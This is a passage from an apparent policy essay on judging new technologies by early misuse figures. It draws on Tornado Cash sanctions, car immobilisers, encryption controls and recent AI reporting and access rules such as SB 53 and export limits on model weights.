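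The U.S. Department of the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. The Treasury's explanation, quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, refers to "novel legal and policy issues". The Treasury did not claim that misuse had fallen, and it warned Americans to be careful with transactions that might help North Korea. The delisting is therefore not evidence that the original fear was mistaken.

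### Forecasts that change what happens

If a government acts on a forecast of misuse and the action works, the forecast will look wrong. Suppose someone had predicted in 1988 that thieves would go on stealing about 9.5 of every 1,000 new cars in the General Motors group. The actual rate in 1992–95 was 2.1, less than a quarter of the prediction. But theft of models without immobilisers fell by only 4%, so if the General Motors group had not had them either, its rate would probably have been about 9.2, close to the prediction.

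The forecaster was predicting misuse without new protection, but we can observe only misuse with it. The difference between the two is the effect of the protection, and measuring it requires a comparison group. Without one, people who raise false alarms can claim credit for preventing disasters that would never have happened. A supporter of the school pager bans could have pointed to a school without pagers as a success, although staff at several Californian schools had rarely seen a pager before the ban.

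A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. Suppose a quarter of Tornado Cash's 1,184 weekly deposits, or 296, were criminal before the sanctions. If only lawful users had then left, 296 of the remaining 307 deposits, or 96%, would have been criminal. An official could have cited that figure as evidence that the mixer had always been a tool for criminals. If lawful users and offenders had left at the same rate, the share would have stayed at 25%.

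Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by making two predictions, one with the proposed rule and one without it. Governments can help by introducing the rule at different times in different places, so that the second prediction can be tested where the rule doesn't yet apply. Britain's NCSC, for example, has predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If power companies respond by fixing their old weaknesses and no attack succeeds, the lack of successful attacks won't by itself show whether the NCSC was wrong.

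### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, whom Orben cites on the difficulty of controlling a technology late, described a problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that applies to all these policies. Governments can change a new technology's course easily, but they know too little about its effects to choose well. By the time they know enough, changing it has become difficult.

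An early misuse figure supplies some of the missing knowledge, but none about later users. Technologies also become harder to control at different rates. Cars were about a century old when immobilisers arrived, but manufacturers could still add them to new cars because owners eventually replace their old ones. Tornado Cash's developers gave up control in 2020, more than two years before the Treasury acted. AI companies do something similar when they publish a model's weights, although people may stop using an old model once better ones appear.

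Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse and whose mistakes show up quickly. A temporary reporting rule meets that standard better than a ban. Publishing a model's weights doesn't meet it at all, so it deserves more scrutiny beforehand than offering the same model through a service that its developer can monitor and withdraw.

### AI rules on reporting, safeguards and access

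Recent rules on reporting AI incidents will produce better records of severe harm, but not of the misuse share. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, a threshold that a gang using a chatbot to steal pensioners' savings is unlikely to reach.

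To estimate the misuse share, governments would need figures that AI companies rarely publish, including the total number of accounts and conversations, the proportion the company screened, and the error rates of its classifiers. Someone would also have to check a random sample by hand, with strict protection for customers' privacy. Officials shouldn't read much into the first few years of any new count, because reports tend to rise when companies have to make them.

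Lawmakers writing rules on safeguards can learn from the 1984 car law, which let manufacturers replace parts marking, the method Congress had chosen, with another method if it was about as effective. SB 53 is somewhat similar in that it requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks but lets them choose most of the methods. A developer can therefore choose methods that don't work. Regulators could check a car company's alternative against theft records, but AI regulators have no comparable records for most kinds of misuse.

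Restrictions on access raise the same problems as the encryption controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted models that anyone could download. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated, much as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys did, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing.

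Companies can instead offer risky abilities only to people they have identified. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity with a government document before using some of its advanced models through the API. These checks have similar limits to those at exchanges, since offenders can use stolen accounts or downloaded models, and the company has to protect the documents it collects. The checks make more sense where closed models are clearly better than open ones at something dangerous, because unverified access then adds more risk.

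### What an early share can justify

An early count is a sound basis for investigating the cases of abuse it includes. The Internet Watch Foundation, for example, didn't need to know what share of all AI images show abuse before reporting the ones it found on a dark web forum. Police can also use early cases to learn which methods offenders prefer, as long as they keep looking for new methods.

The current share of users who are offenders also helps estimate how many lawful users a rule will burden for each offender. If that share is s, a check on everyone affects (1 − s)/s lawful users per offender. The table assumes that each check costs a lawful user $2 in time and trouble.

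| Misuse share of users | Lawful users checked per offender | Cost to them per offender |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | $6 |
| 1% | 99 | $198 |
| 0.1% | 999 | $1,998 |

If the check stops only half of the offenders, the cost per offender stopped doubles. That cost can still be acceptable. Most Dutch drivers who paid for immobilisers would never have had their cars stolen, but €1,700 per theft prevented was a small price. Governments should repeat the calculation as offenders' share of users changes, because a check that costs lawful users $6 per offender in its first year may cost them $1,998 in its tenth.

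An early share of criminal users can't justify a permanent ban. Half of bitcoin's users were criminals at the start of 2016, but about nine in ten of those who joined over the next sixteen months were lawful, so a ban based on the early share would have mostly affected lawful users. Other harms, such as ransomware, might have been reasons for a ban, but they would have needed their own evidence. If a legislature had to act on the early share, it could have passed a restriction that expired after two years unless renewed, which would at least have required it to reconsider.

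A low early share can't show that a technology is safe either. It may reflect poor detection, and offenders may not yet have found the most harmful use. Hughes and colleagues' reassuring study of criminal forums, for example, ended only weeks before AI-assisted attacks began to rise.

### Acting early or waiting

Early action is easiest to defend when a safeguard is cheap and the possible harm is large. Suppose a new technology has a one in ten chance of causing $10 billion of harm next year, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. A $200 million safeguard that would halve the harm is worth buying because it prevents $500 million of expected harm, although nine times out of ten people will later think the money was wasted. A ban that would prevent all of the harm but destroy $3 billion of lawful benefits is not worth it.

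Delaying safeguards also harms people. In 1967 a US presidential commission called for a fundamental change to car ignitions. New ignition locks reduced theft in the 1970s, but thieves learned to break them, and General Motors didn't fit its first immobilisers until 1986. Ekblom considers waiting for crimes to mount the least desirable course, and would rather have designers "think thief" before a product goes on sale. The case for acting early is even stronger when a developer is about to do something irreversible.

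However, governments that act early often choose the wrong remedy, as Congress did with numbered parts and the Clinton administration did with Clipper. The effects of a bad rule can last for years, as the weak keys still on websites in 2015 showed. Ekblom himself warns that false alarms are costly. Criminals may also take longer than expected to adopt a tool, which gives governments time to learn which uses are dangerous and aim a rule at those.

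On balance, the evidence favours adopting cheap safeguards and reporting rules early, and waiting for better data before imposing broad bans. But waiting helps only if someone collects the data. US courts first published counts of wiretaps that encountered encryption in their report for 2000. That was seven years after the government proposed the Clipper chip, and the same year it gave up most of its export controls on encryption.
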